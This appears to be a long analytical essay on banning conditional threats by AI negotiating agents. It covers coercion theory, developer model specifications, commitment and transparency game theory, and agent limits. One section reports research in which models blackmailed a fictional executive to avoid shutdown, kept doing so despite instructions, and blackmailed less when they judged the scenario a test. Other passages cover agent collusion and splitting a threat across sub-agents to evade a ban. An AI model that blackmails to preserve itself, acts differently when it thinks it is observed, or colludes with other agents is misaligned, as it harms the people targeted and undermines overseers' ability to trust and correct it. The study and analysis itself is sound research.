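In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick called a proposal a threat if the proposed act would leave the other person worse off than the normal or expected course of events, and an offer if it would leave him better off. Nozick saw that "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. For example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day might say one morning that he will skip the beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick uses whichever course the recipient would prefer, so the slave faces a threat.

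Alan Wertheimer relied on moral judgements throughout *Coercion* (1987). He held that a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the other person worse off than he has a right to be. That resembles how courts reason, but someone must first settle what rights the person has. David Zimmerman tried to avoid moral judgements in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). In his example, an employer kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island, and then offers him a badly paid job there. The man gains by accepting, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because the employer is keeping him from the better situation he had before. The same wage from a second employer, who had no part in the kidnapping, would be exploitative but not coercive.

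When the two firms divide 100, whether a demand for 70 is a threat depends on the baseline. If firm B refuses and firm A's agent walks away, firm B gets nothing, which is worse than the even split it expected but no worse than if the firms had never met. If the baseline is what firm B expected, nearly every final offer becomes a threat and the agent can hardly negotiate. If the baseline is a world without any dealings between the firms, the agent is allowed to commit to its demand for 70, and the ban does nothing to prevent the clash in which bystanders lose 50.

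The same choice of baseline decides many other cases. All the acts below leave the counterpart worse off than it would normally be, so using its normal position as the baseline can't distinguish between them.

| Act | Worse off than if the two had never dealt? | Worse off than it has a right to be? |
|---|---|---|
| Walking away from talks | No | No |
| Going on strike | No | No, where the strike is legal |
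| Cutting off supplies it depends on | Often | Depends on the contract |
| Suing over an unpaid debt | No, apart from legal costs | No |
| Enforcing an agreed penalty | Often | No |
| Ending cooperation after it cheats | No | No |
| Striking back after it attacks | Yes | No, if the response is proportionate |
| Publishing a true but damaging secret | Yes | Often no |

A baseline of rights handles blackmail, the last row, badly. Publishing a secret is often legal, and so is asking for money, but asking for money in return for silence is a crime. Lawyers call this the paradox of blackmail. James Lindgren argues in *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984) that the blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. A spouse, the police or the shareholders would want to know the secret, and the blackmailer uses their interest for his own gain.

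If threats are defined against a baseline in which the parties have no dealings with each other, blackmail correctly counts as a threat. But so do agreed penalties and self-defence, so a ban that uses this baseline needs exemptions for them.

### A definition and its hard cases

An agent could work with the following definition. It makes a banned threat if it leads the counterpart to believe that its principal's side will do something unless the counterpart complies, and both of these are true:

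- The act would leave the counterpart worse off than if the two sides had never dealt with each other.
- The principal would not choose the act if it had no effect on what the counterpart does.

The ban exempts remedies that the counterpart freely accepted beforehand or that a court will decide on. It also exempts a proportionate response to an attack, where an attack is an act that would push the principal below the same baseline.

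Under this definition, an agent may always walk away, and a strike is a collective way of doing so. Rail workers don't want to lose their pay, so they strike only to put pressure on the railway, but this leaves it no worse off than if it had never hired them. Sabotaging the track would leave the railway worse off than that, so it would not count as walking away.

Threats to withhold a benefit are harder to classify. Suppose firm B earns 100 a year using firm A's parts, and would have earned 80 with another supplier from the start. It has since built its machines around firm A's parts, so if deliveries stopped tomorrow, it would earn only 20 this year while it refitted. Firm A's agent now demands an extra 50 to keep delivering. Firm B pays to avoid losing 80, and ends up with 50. The ban applies because firm B would have been better off if it had never met firm A. If firm B could switch suppliers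 overnight and still earn 80, the same demand would just be a price rise. The agent could therefore avoid the ban by giving firm B enough notice to refit.

A warning differs from a threat because the principal would carry out the act anyway, as Schelling's householder would call the police on a trespasser. Firm A could try to turn a threat into a warning by giving itself a reason to act, such as a contract with a newspaper that pays it 15 for firm B's secret. It would then choose to publish even if publishing gave it no leverage over firm B. The test must therefore be based on what firm A would have chosen before it began preparing for the negotiation.

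An agent can't observe its principal's motives, but it can check whether compliance would remove the reason for the threatened act. If someone threatens to call the police on a trespasser, the reason to call ends when the trespasser leaves. But if someone threatens to reveal a firm's secret unless it pays, any reason the public had to know the secret remains after the payment. A principal could invent a reason that passes this test, but the test would at least stop crude cases.

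Lawsuits show why the ban needs an exemption for courts. Suppose firm B owes firm A 40 and a suit costs 15. If the suit succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it is worth 17 to firm A on average, and an agent that threatens to sue is only giving a warning. If the suit succeeds 25 per cent of the time, firm A loses 5 on average and would sue only to force a settlement. The exemption still lets the agent threaten the weaker suit, since a judge will decide what firm B owes. But it should cover only the matter in dispute. It should not let an agent offer to keep quiet about firm B's tax fraud in return for a better price, because that leverage belongs to the tax authority.

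Penalty clauses help make promises reliable, and firm B accepts them when it signs. But a stronger firm can hide a threat in a contract by setting an absurd penalty for a trivial breach. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that a penalty is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed. An agent could apply the same standard.

In repeated dealings, an agent can deter its counterpart from cheating without making a banned threat. Suppose the two firms from the Prisoner's Dilemma example face the same choice every week. Firm A's agent announces that if firm B cheats this week, firm A will not cooperate next week. Cheating would gain firm B 20 now (70 instead of 50) and lose it 30 next week (20 instead of 50), so firm B will keep the deal unless it values next week's money at less than two thirds of this week's. The ban doesn't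 cover this threat because carrying it out only returns both firms to what they get without a working deal. The ban would apply if the agent also threatened to sabotage firm B's warehouse, since that would leave firm B with less than it gets without a working deal.

Deterrence also requires an exemption, because a state that promises to strike back is threatening harm it might not want to carry out after an attack. Both sides in a conflict usually say they are defending themselves, so the definition counts an action as an attack only if it leaves the other side worse off than if the two had no dealings. An unfair demand does not count as an attack. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which went to war because they had different standards of fairness, would both have broken this rule. But Fearon's declining state could still threaten to fight next year rather than accept 20 per cent, because its rival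 can demand the other 80 per cent only through the prospect of war.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) has no rule about threats in bargaining. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the spec from September 2025 to August 2026, on such topics as teenage users, mental health and the limits of an agent's autonomy, but none deals with threats or negotiation. Several of the 2025 rules are still relevant to the subject.

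| OpenAI's rule for its models | Can a user override it? | What it means for threats |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help with illicit acts | No | Rules out criminal extortion and blackmail |
| Pursue no goals of your own, such as avoiding shutdown | No | Rules out threats that an agent makes for itself |
| Don't manipulate the political views of particular people or groups | No | Leaves commercial pressure alone |
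| Don't mislead users or third parties | Yes, explicitly | Lets a principal order a bluff |
| Don't harass or abuse people | Yes, explicitly | Lets a principal order a hostile tone |

The gap is widest for threats that are harmful but legal. OpenAI forbids a model to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, but it has no equally specific rule against one that plays on a purchasing manager's insecurities to get a better price. Its list of high-risk activities that an agent may never undertake without explicit authorisation includes hacking and deception but not coercion.

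A ban would also be harder to apply because of OpenAI's general rule that its models should assume good intentions and never question a user about his intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Intent is often what separates a threat from a warning. OpenAI would have to make an exception for threats, or have its models rely on an outward sign, such as whether compliance removes the reason for the announced act.

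An AI company would also have to choose how firmly to impose the ban. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A ban that users can switch off would prevent some careless threats, but the firms keenest to make threats would switch it off with a one-sentence instruction. A hard rule would bind everyone, including a principal with a good reason for an exception. OpenAI says it adds hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it thinks they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. A middle course would let a company that builds a product on the model lift the ban, but would not let that company's customers do so.

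Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has no rule on threats in bargaining either. Anthropic briefly addresses negotiation, where Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should also act as a highly ethical professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, and treats coercion as one sign that someone is seeking power illegitimately.

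Most of this guides Claude's judgement rather than setting fixed rules. Publishing firm B's secrets unless it pays would plainly harm a third party, so Claude should refuse. A locked-in demand for 70 is much less clear, since a tough but honest professional might make one.

Anthropic's strict standard of honesty also makes an agent's threats more credible, because a counterpart that knows the agent never bluffs can infer that its principal means to carry them out. The earlier threat of 100 of damage works only if firm B thinks it more than 30 per cent likely to be real. An honest agent easily meets that threshold, which a known bluffer may not. A developer that forbids its models to lie therefore has more reason to forbid them to threaten.

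### Adding cooperative principles

Some AI safety researchers instead propose telling models how to bargain well, by adding principles of "cooperative intelligence" to specifications and constitutions. A model advising on a negotiation would automatically look for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one side better off and nobody worse off. It would also use established methods of resolving conflict and consider each side's needs as well as its announced positions. The researchers worry that AI advisers without these skills will miss good deals or push their principals towards hard-line positions that end in deadlock.

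Related principles would have a model offer several options with their long-term consequences, acknowledge when someone has told it to be persuasive, and flag and revise manipulative language. These practices could help a principal notice a threat they hadn't meant to make.

The proposal is attractive mainly because a developer can change a written document more quickly and easily than it can retrain agents in realistic negotiations. But its proponents acknowledge its limits. It does nothing about people who steal a model or retrain it for their own ends, and users may trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Nobody can be sure that a model has learned what the document means. The disasters that the principles should prevent are hypothetical, so it is hard to test whether the principles work, and a developer might feel safer than it is. The proponents call the details preliminary and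 want experts in negotiation to revise them.

They also point out that a crude ban can backfire. Models told by their developers not to be persuasive sometimes give the same persuasive answer and add that the user should believe what he wants. Similarly, a model forbidden to make threats might make an extortionate demand and add "you are of course free to decline."

Cooperative principles would help most when the two sides have overlooked a deal that is better for both. They do much less to settle who gets what. If the sides are dividing 100, neither a 50–50 split nor a 70–30 split is a Pareto improvement on the other, so a model could follow these principles and still hold out for 70. A developer that wants to stop threats would still need a rule about threats.

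### Blackmail in simulated companies

It is unclear whether such a rule would change what models do. The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email. In the main experiment, each model had the goal of promoting American competitiveness. It then read in the company's messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that the same executive was having an affair. Nobody suggested that the model use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

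Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail almost disappeared in a control version where the model faced no replacement and no conflict with its goal, so the models were responding to the situation rather than simply using any secret they found. But the researchers had designed that situation to leave few other options, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in an ordinary office. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

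The researchers also gave the models written instructions not to endanger people or use employees' personal affairs as leverage, which is close to a ban on this exact threat. Blackmail became less common but was still far from rare. Some models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. So a line in an agent's instructions is a weak safeguard when the agent has a strong reason to break it.

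Rules that a developer trains into a model may do better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing anyone in this test. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar situations had helped only modestly, but examples that also explained the reasons for the behaviour worked much better. A developer that bans threats should therefore probably explain what is wrong with them as well as list the forbidden kinds.

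A perfect score on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may recognise the test. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in under 7 per cent of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. OpenAI describes a related problem with its own training, in which a model can give the right answers for reasons its developers did not intend and then behave differently in a new situation.

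All these models threatened someone to protect themselves or their goal, against the wishes of the company they worked for. An agent in a negotiation would more often threaten because its principal wanted it to, and a model that has learned not to blackmail its employer may still blackmail its employer's rivals. The simulated crises run by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues are closer to that case, and the models in them threatened nuclear strikes quite readily. But those results don't show whether a written rule would have prevented the threats.

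Developers could test whether models obey a ban on conditional threats. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI says the tests cover as many of the document's assertions as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports that newer models do better, partly because older ones are tested on policies written after they were trained. The Model Spec has no rule on threats in bargaining, so these tests don't measure whether models would obey one. If OpenAI added a rule, the hard cases of strikes, lawsuits and supply cuts would make good test questions, with a principal in each who pushes for the threat.

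### Three ways to write the ban

A developer might ban every threat that meets the definition, only those that would harm bystanders, or only those that nobody can call off.

| The ban covers | The agent may still | A principal's easiest way round it | Against threats from others, the agent can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threat that meets the definition | Walk away, warn, sue over a real dispute, hold out for 70 | Send the threat personally | Refuse to pay, and threaten a proportionate response to an attack |
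| Threats that would harm bystanders | Blackmail one person, or threaten damage confined to firm B | Aim the harm more narrowly | Refuse to pay, and threaten the attacker alone |
| Irrevocable threats | Make any threat that someone can still call off | Threaten greater damage | Refuse to pay, and make any deterrent threat that isn't automatic |

Whatever its scope, the ban applies only to the agent. A manager at firm A can still email firm B herself, demand 30 for her silence, and have the agent arrange the payment. To have much effect, the ban must therefore also forbid the agent to collect on a threat that it knows its principal has made. The manager may not tell the agent about the threat, but she still has to write it herself, in her own name and with her own legal liability. She can also write only so many threats, whereas an agent that closes 400 contracts a day could attach one to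 every contract if there were no ban.

She could also switch to a capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and train to ignore the ban. A more careful principal could split the job, asking one agent for background on firm B's managers and another to draft a forceful letter, so that neither sees the whole threat. OpenAI's rule that sub-agents must stay within the limits of the agent they work for would not prevent this, since neither agent works for the other.

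The full ban does little to hinder an honest firm, because it leaves the agent nearly all the ordinary tools of commerce, and much of what it forbids is already a crime. How much it hinders states depends on the exemption for self-defence. A developer could drop that exemption to make the rule simpler, but its models could then no longer help deter an attack, and Fearon's example suggests that this might sometimes make war more likely.

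A ban only on threats that would harm bystanders is appealing because it targets harm to people who have no say in the dispute. OpenAI already tells its models to prefer actions that disrupt non-users as little as possible. But almost any harm to firm B reaches its staff or customers. If every such loss counts, the narrower ban prohibits nearly as much as a full ban. If only large losses count, principals will aim their threats at individuals, and the purest form of blackmail, in which a single person has everything to lose, remains allowed. The narrower ban would work better against threats that rely mainly on harm to the public, such as shutting down a hospital's computers or striking a city.

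Under this version, a rail union's agent may threaten a strike that would hurt passengers, because a strike does not meet the definition of a threat. A developer could extend the ban to any refusal that harms bystanders. In the example of the two firms, bystanders always lose 50 when talks fail, so an agent bound by this ban could never walk away, and firm B's agent could demand 99.

A ban on irrevocable threats is the narrowest version. It would forbid an automatic nuclear system like the one in the survey by Schwartz and Horowitz, and it would prevent disasters that start with a faulty sensor. It would do much less to stop ordinary extortion, because a principal with a reputation for ruthlessness hardly needs to make its threats irrevocable, and others can compensate for weaker credibility by threatening more damage. Like an execution veto, this version therefore needs a cap on the harm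 an agent may threaten.

None of the three versions stops an agent from locking in a demand for 70, because that demand leaves firm B no worse off than if it had stayed away. A developer that wants to prevent clashes between agents would have to forbid irrevocable demands, whether or not they count as threats. Such a rule would be easier to apply, because a model would have to check whether a demand can be withdrawn instead of judging a principal's motives.

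All three versions let an agent refuse to give in to threats and announce this in advance. A policy of never paying is a firm commitment but not a threat, because it leaves a blackmailer no worse off than if he had never made contact. If firm B's agent knows that firm A's agent never pays, it gains nothing from firm A by threatening 100 of damage, and carrying out the threat would only cost it money. The policy can fail if firm B's agent committed itself to the threat before learning of the policy, or if it wants to frighten its next victim. Firm A then suffers the damage, and under the full ban it may respond only in proportion.

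## Transparency about commitments and about limits

A policy of never paying and a demand for 70 both avoid a fight only if the other agent learns of them in time. Transparency can therefore prevent some conflicts that vetoes and bans would not.

Unlike the other options, transparency about commitments also makes threats more believable. In the earlier example, firm B refused to pay 30 to avert 100 of damage because it thought the threat was only 10 per cent likely to be real. If firm B's agent could verify that refusing would automatically trigger the damage, firm B would pay, even if firm A asked for 99.

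### What a firm discloses and to whom

A firm can disclose a commitment its agent has made, the agent's instructions, or a limit on what the agent may do. The effect depends on who sees the disclosure.

| | If the principal sees it | If the counterpart sees it | If a regulator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A commitment** | Can call off a bad one in time | Can avoid a clash, but finds demands and threats more credible | Can warn of a clash or stop an illegal threat |
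| **The agent's instructions** | Can correct a misunderstanding | Learns the least that the firm will accept | Can work out who was at fault |
| **A limit on the agent** | Knows when the agent will need help | Can ignore threats that the limit blocks | Can certify the limit and keep the rest private |

Disclosure to a principal or a regulator doesn't weaken the firm's bargaining position, provided the counterpart doesn't find out. Telling the counterpart can cost the firm money. For example, if firm B's agent reads that firm A has told its own agent to accept 20 as a last resort, firm B's agent will offer 20.

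Firms that can choose what to disclose will mostly disclose what makes them look unlikely to back down. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, summarise a result from the 1980s about parties who can prove what they know. Under a range of conditions, others treat silence as bad news, so everyone ends up acting as if all the information were public. If nobody can overrule firm A's agent, firm A will want to prove it, because the proof makes a demand for 70 credible. Firm B will then assume that an agent without such proof can be overruled by a manager. Voluntary transparency therefore favours the agents that are hardest to stop. The effect is weaker if proof is expensive, or if firm B can't tell whether firm A is able to provide any.

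### Visible and hidden instructions

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, studied players who send agents to play for them under contracts that everyone knows. They showed that any Pareto optimal outcome, one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. A clash over the 100 is not Pareto optimal, because both firms would gain from almost any agreement. Visible contracts could therefore rule out a clash, but each firm still prefers the contracts that give it 70.

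Fershtman and colleagues illustrate the result with two competing producers. "Pareto optimal" here refers only to the welfare of the players in the game, so visible contracts might also help the producers limit output and raise prices at their customers' expense.

Katz found that a hidden contract helps the principal much less than a visible one. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, consider an intermediate case in which the counterpart can see that it faces an agent but can't see the agent's contract. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who plays for himself accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. The responder can instead hire an agent for less than $4 and pay the agent either for accepting any offer or only for refusing $1 and accepting $5.

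The proposer sees the agent and reasons that nobody would pay someone to accept $1 when he could accept it himself for free. He concludes that the agent has the tough contract and offers $5. In another equilibrium, the proposer would treat the hiring as a mistake and still offer $1. Koçkesen and Ok find this less plausible, because people rarely hire someone by accident.

The proposer's reasoning works less well for AI agents. A firm may use one simply because it costs less than a human negotiator, so the agent's presence is weak evidence about its instructions. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal can't renegotiate the contract once play has begun, but firm A can rewrite its agent's instructions at any time.

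### When the counterpart might misread a commitment

The other side may see a commitment only imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side's view of the move is even slightly unreliable.

Suppose firm A's agent moves first, and firm B's agent receives a report of the move that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the report were perfect, firm A's agent would commit and firm B's agent would give way. With an imperfect report, the firms can end up in a different equilibrium, where both expect firm A's agent to stay flexible and firm B's agent to commit. If firm B's agent then receives a report that firm A's agent has committed, it dismisses the report as an error and commits anyway. Firm A would get nothing by committing, so its agent stays flexible and firm A gets 30. The outcome in which firm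 A gets 70 is still possible, but moving first no longer guarantees it.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim holds only if players never randomise. If the first mover is slightly unpredictable, a report of its move provides information that the other side has reason to act on. They showed that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with this kind of randomisation, and that its outcome is close to the one with perfect reports when errors are rare. Errors also seem to affect people less than Bagwell's theory predicts. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes an experiment with four versions of a similar game, each with reports of a different quality, and finds no support for his result among experienced players.

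Commitment can also lose its value when checking it is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first move leaves both players with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. A player who already expects a commitment won't pay to check it, so the other player has little reason to make one. Here too, the value of commitment returns if players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also survive in contests where the second player chooses how much to spend on observing the first move more precisely.

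Small errors and slight difficulty in verifying commitments therefore probably don't make them useless. A regulator could still make promises easy to verify without doing the same for threats.

### When news of a commitment arrives late

Delay is a more serious problem than error. Suppose the two firms' agents both try to commit to 70, and with probability d their commitments cross unseen. The demands then clash and both firms get 0. Otherwise, one agent commits first and the other sees this in time to give way. Each agent is equally likely to be first, so each firm expects

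(1 − d) × (70 + 30) / 2 = 50(1 − d).

If the other agent tries to commit, staying flexible earns 30 and trying to commit earns 50(1 − d) on average, so trying to commit is better when d is below 0.4. Trying to commit is also better against a flexible agent, because it earns 70 instead of 50. So both agents try to commit whenever d is below 0.4, and they clash with probability d.

If neither agent can see anything, they clash 16 per cent of the time, as in the original example. For any d between 0.16 and 0.4, they clash more often. Each agent takes the risk because it will probably either commit first or see the other's commitment in time.

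When d is above 0.4, racing every time is too dangerous. Each agent then tries to commit with probability 0.4/d, and clashes happen with probability 0.16/d. Partial visibility is therefore worse than none for every d between 0.16 and 1.

| Chance that commitments cross unseen (d) | Chance that each agent tries to commit | Chance of a clash | Each firm expects | Bystanders expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
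| 0% | 100% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 45 | −5 |
| 16% | 100% | 16% | 42 | −8 |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 35 | −15 |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 30 | −20 |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 40 | −10 |
| 100% (neither sees anything) | 40% | 16% | 42 | −8 |

The value of d depends on how fast news travels compared with how fast agents commit. If each agent commits at a random moment in the same hour, d is about 3 per cent when news takes one minute, 16 per cent when it takes five, and 44 per cent when it takes fifteen. If each commits at a random moment in the same second, news has to arrive within about 80 milliseconds to keep d at 16 per cent.

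Firms that differ from each other may avoid the race to commit first. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) study two producers who can each commit to a quantity early or wait, in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*. Committing early is riskier for the producer with higher costs, so they conclude that only the low-cost producer will do so. Two agents that know which firm would lose more if both committed early might settle who goes first in the same way.

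### Checking what an agent will do

Seeing an agent's commitment helps only if the commitment controls what the agent does. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise condition under which disclosure is useless. If each side can make its program do anything without changing what the other side sees, neither program can reward or punish what the other actually does. The possible outcomes (without randomising) are then the same as if nobody had disclosed anything. For example, if firm A publishes its agent's code but can override it with a hidden instruction, firm B learns nothing useful from the published code.

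Testing has the same weakness. Firm B could run a hundred trial negotiations with firm A's agent, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that this deters bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell a trial from a real negotiation. Claude Opus 4 might have passed such a test, because it blackmailed far more often when it concluded that its situation was real.

Reading the agent's neural network would not help much either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, so comparing two networks may reveal little. It proposes that agents write their strategies as readable programs and use language models to interpret them. No general method can predict what every program will do, but an agent could restrict itself to simple programs.

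Firm B would still need evidence that the readable program controls what firm A's agent does. An auditor could inspect the developer's training data and rewards to rule out a model trained to break contracts. But the audit would not show how the model behaves in situations unlike its training, what instructions firm A adds later, or whether firm A plans to switch to a different agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that agents from different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

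Partial information can still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a Prisoner's Dilemma among eight short programs and varied how much each knew about its opponent. Cooperation generally rose with transparency, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. But they treat this cooperation as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might collude instead. The two firms' customers could have the same worry about agents that know enough about each other to keep prices high.

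### Revealing a secret only to an agent that is bound

Wars and failed deals can also result from facts that one side can't safely reveal. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example below, in which two countries dispute a territory. The numbers are illustrative.

The territory is worth 100, and a war would cost each country 10. Country 2 would win 60 per cent of the time if it is strong and 20 per cent if it is weak, so it expects either 50 or 10 from fighting. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that country 2 is strong, and can make one offer:

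- If it offers 50, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 50.
- If it offers 10, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 keeps 90. A strong one fights, and country 1 expects 30. The average is 78.

Country 1 therefore offers 10, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 could then attack the weak point, gaining 5 while country 2 lost 25. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, because even if country 1 raised its offer to 55, the attack would leave country 2 with 30, less than it expects from war.

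*Conditional disclosure* solves this problem. Country 2's agent reveals its strength only if country 1's agent has committed to offer 55 to a strong opponent and not to exploit the weak point. The countries then avoid war, and country 1 gets 45 instead of 30, while country 2 gets 55 instead of 50. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents capable of conditional disclosure can always reach an efficient outcome in some equilibrium, which is not true of agents that can only disclose unconditionally.

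The general proof relies on punishing any player whose agent departs from the plan, and some of those punishments might break a ban on conditional threats. In the example, though, country 2's agent only has to keep its secret, which the ban allows.

Two such agents could also wait for each other forever, since each needs to know what the other will do before it discloses anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton prevent this with a program that occasionally discloses and cooperates without checking. This makes the program slightly exploitable, but if it skips the check 1 per cent of the time, a cheating agent can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

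An agent that shares its code may reveal private information as well as its strategy. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing the two separately, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. They acknowledge that today's AI systems and institutions lack the transparency and commitment ability that the scheme needs.

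### Language models that read each other's strategies

Language models can already predict fairly well from code how simple strategies will behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models may do better, but an agent with o4-mini's 88 per cent accuracy would misjudge about one program in eight.

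Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. After each match, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. Only the agents told to deceive often wrote code designed to mislead a reader, but they didn't score much better than their opponents.

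Readable code did not reliably favour honest agents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated long-run competition in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In a grid game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their score drove out both the cooperative and the deceptive agents. The agents' programs also soon stopped analysing the opponent's code during play, as the agents adapted to earlier matches.

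In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) used strategies written in plain language instead of code. One player either splits a sum of 60 evenly with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. Glass paired nine strategies in every combination. The highest-scoring strategy shared only with players who would share with it. "Always keep" came last, and "always share" came second to last.

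GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with the original decisions on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. The disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as reciprocal. If such a mistake leads to a wrongful refusal, the player whose strategy was misread loses about as much as it would by sharing needlessly with five others.

Players with clear strategies could still conflict. One refused to share with players who were generous to exploiters, while another refused to share with anyone who would exploit the generous. They could read each other's rules and still refused to share. Like Kokotajlo's two AI systems, they disagreed about what was fair, and transparency exposed the disagreement without resolving it. Glass's game also leaves out the hardest part of verification, which is checking that players follow the strategies they publish,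 because the judge applied every strategy as written.

### Logs, registries, identification and notice

The easiest transparency requirement to justify is a log for the principal that records each commitment, its terms, its expiry date and anyone who can release the firm from it. Software outside the agent should write the log, since an agent's description of its own actions can be wrong. A manager whose agent closes 400 contracts a day also needs running totals for each counterpart and an alert for any irrevocable commitment. The log should stay private unless a regulator needs it, because it could show a counterpart the least that the firm will accept.

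A registry of standing commitments could prevent clashing demands, but a slow one might do more harm than good. If agents commit within minutes and the registry updates every hour, many will still commit without seeing each other's demands. A better design would make a demand binding only once the registry accepts it, and would reject any demand that conflicts with an earlier entry. This brings d to 0. To avoid rewarding the fastest agent, the registry could draw lots among demands that arrive in the same minute. Like the coin toss for cooling-off periods, this would work better with a cap on demands.

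For a registry to work, courts would have to refuse to enforce unregistered demands, but a firm might still bind itself through a smart contract that no court controls. The registry should reject threats, because an official entry would help prove that a threat is serious. Only the counterpart and the regulator should see an entry, because otherwise competing sellers could use the registry to coordinate prices.

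Rules on identification should specify what the identity covers. The principal's name establishes who is liable for a broken promise, and a stable identity lets an agent build a reputation. But neither shows how the agent will bargain if the principal can change the agent's instructions without changing its identity. Duclaux and colleagues' reasoning implies that a useful certificate would have to change whenever the agent's model version, instructions, limits or anything else that could alter its behaviour changes. The certificate could do this without revealing the instructions.

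Warning bystanders in advance reduces the harm to them when talks fail. Suppose a warning of a possible strike lets rail passengers make other plans, which cuts their loss from 50 to 20. If talks fail 16 per cent of the time, the passengers' expected loss falls from 8 to 3.2. The two sides would still commit as often as before.

Publicity can also make a dispute harder to settle. A notice that named each side's demands could leave both sides, like Anna Hazare, unable to back down without losing credibility. An extortionist might welcome an official warning that frightened the public into pressing the victim to pay. The notice should therefore come from a regulator and name the service at risk and the likely date, but leave out each side's demands.

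## Whether a limited agent is exploited by rivals without limits

A firm that discloses a limit on its agent also shows its rivals what the agent can't do. If firm A's agent can't lock in a demand and firm B's agent can, firm B will demand 70 and firm A will have to settle for 30. Firm A's agent is then exploitable, because a known limit predictably makes it accept worse terms. Critics can raise this objection against any limit on commitment power. It rests on five premises:

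1. Rivals can make commitments that hold.
2. Rivals know about the limit.
3. The limit stops the agent from resisting demands as well as from making them.
4. Nobody punishes a rival that exploits the agent.
5. The principal's loss matters more than the reduction in conflict.

The example of the two firms takes the first four for granted, so it shows the objection at its strongest.

### What a one-sided limit costs

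Suppose a limited agent always stays flexible, while an unlimited one may commit to 70. Each firm decides whether to accept a limit and can see the other's decision. If only one agent is limited, the other can safely commit every time.

| | Firm B's agent is limited | Firm B's agent is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's agent is limited** | A 50, B 50, bystanders 0 | A 30, B 70, bystanders 0 |
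| **Firm A's agent is unlimited** | A 70, B 30, bystanders 0 | A 42, B 42, bystanders −8 |

The bottom right cell shows the averages when each agent commits 40 per cent of the time. Firm A earns more without a limit whether firm B accepts one (70 instead of 50) or refuses (42 instead of 30). The same is true for firm B. The decision to accept a limit is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both firms refuse and expect 42, although each would get 50 if both accepted.

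A one-sided limit still ends the conflict. Compared with no limits at all, firm A, which accepts the limit, loses 12, while firm B gains 28 and bystanders avoid an expected loss of 8. The total rises by 24.

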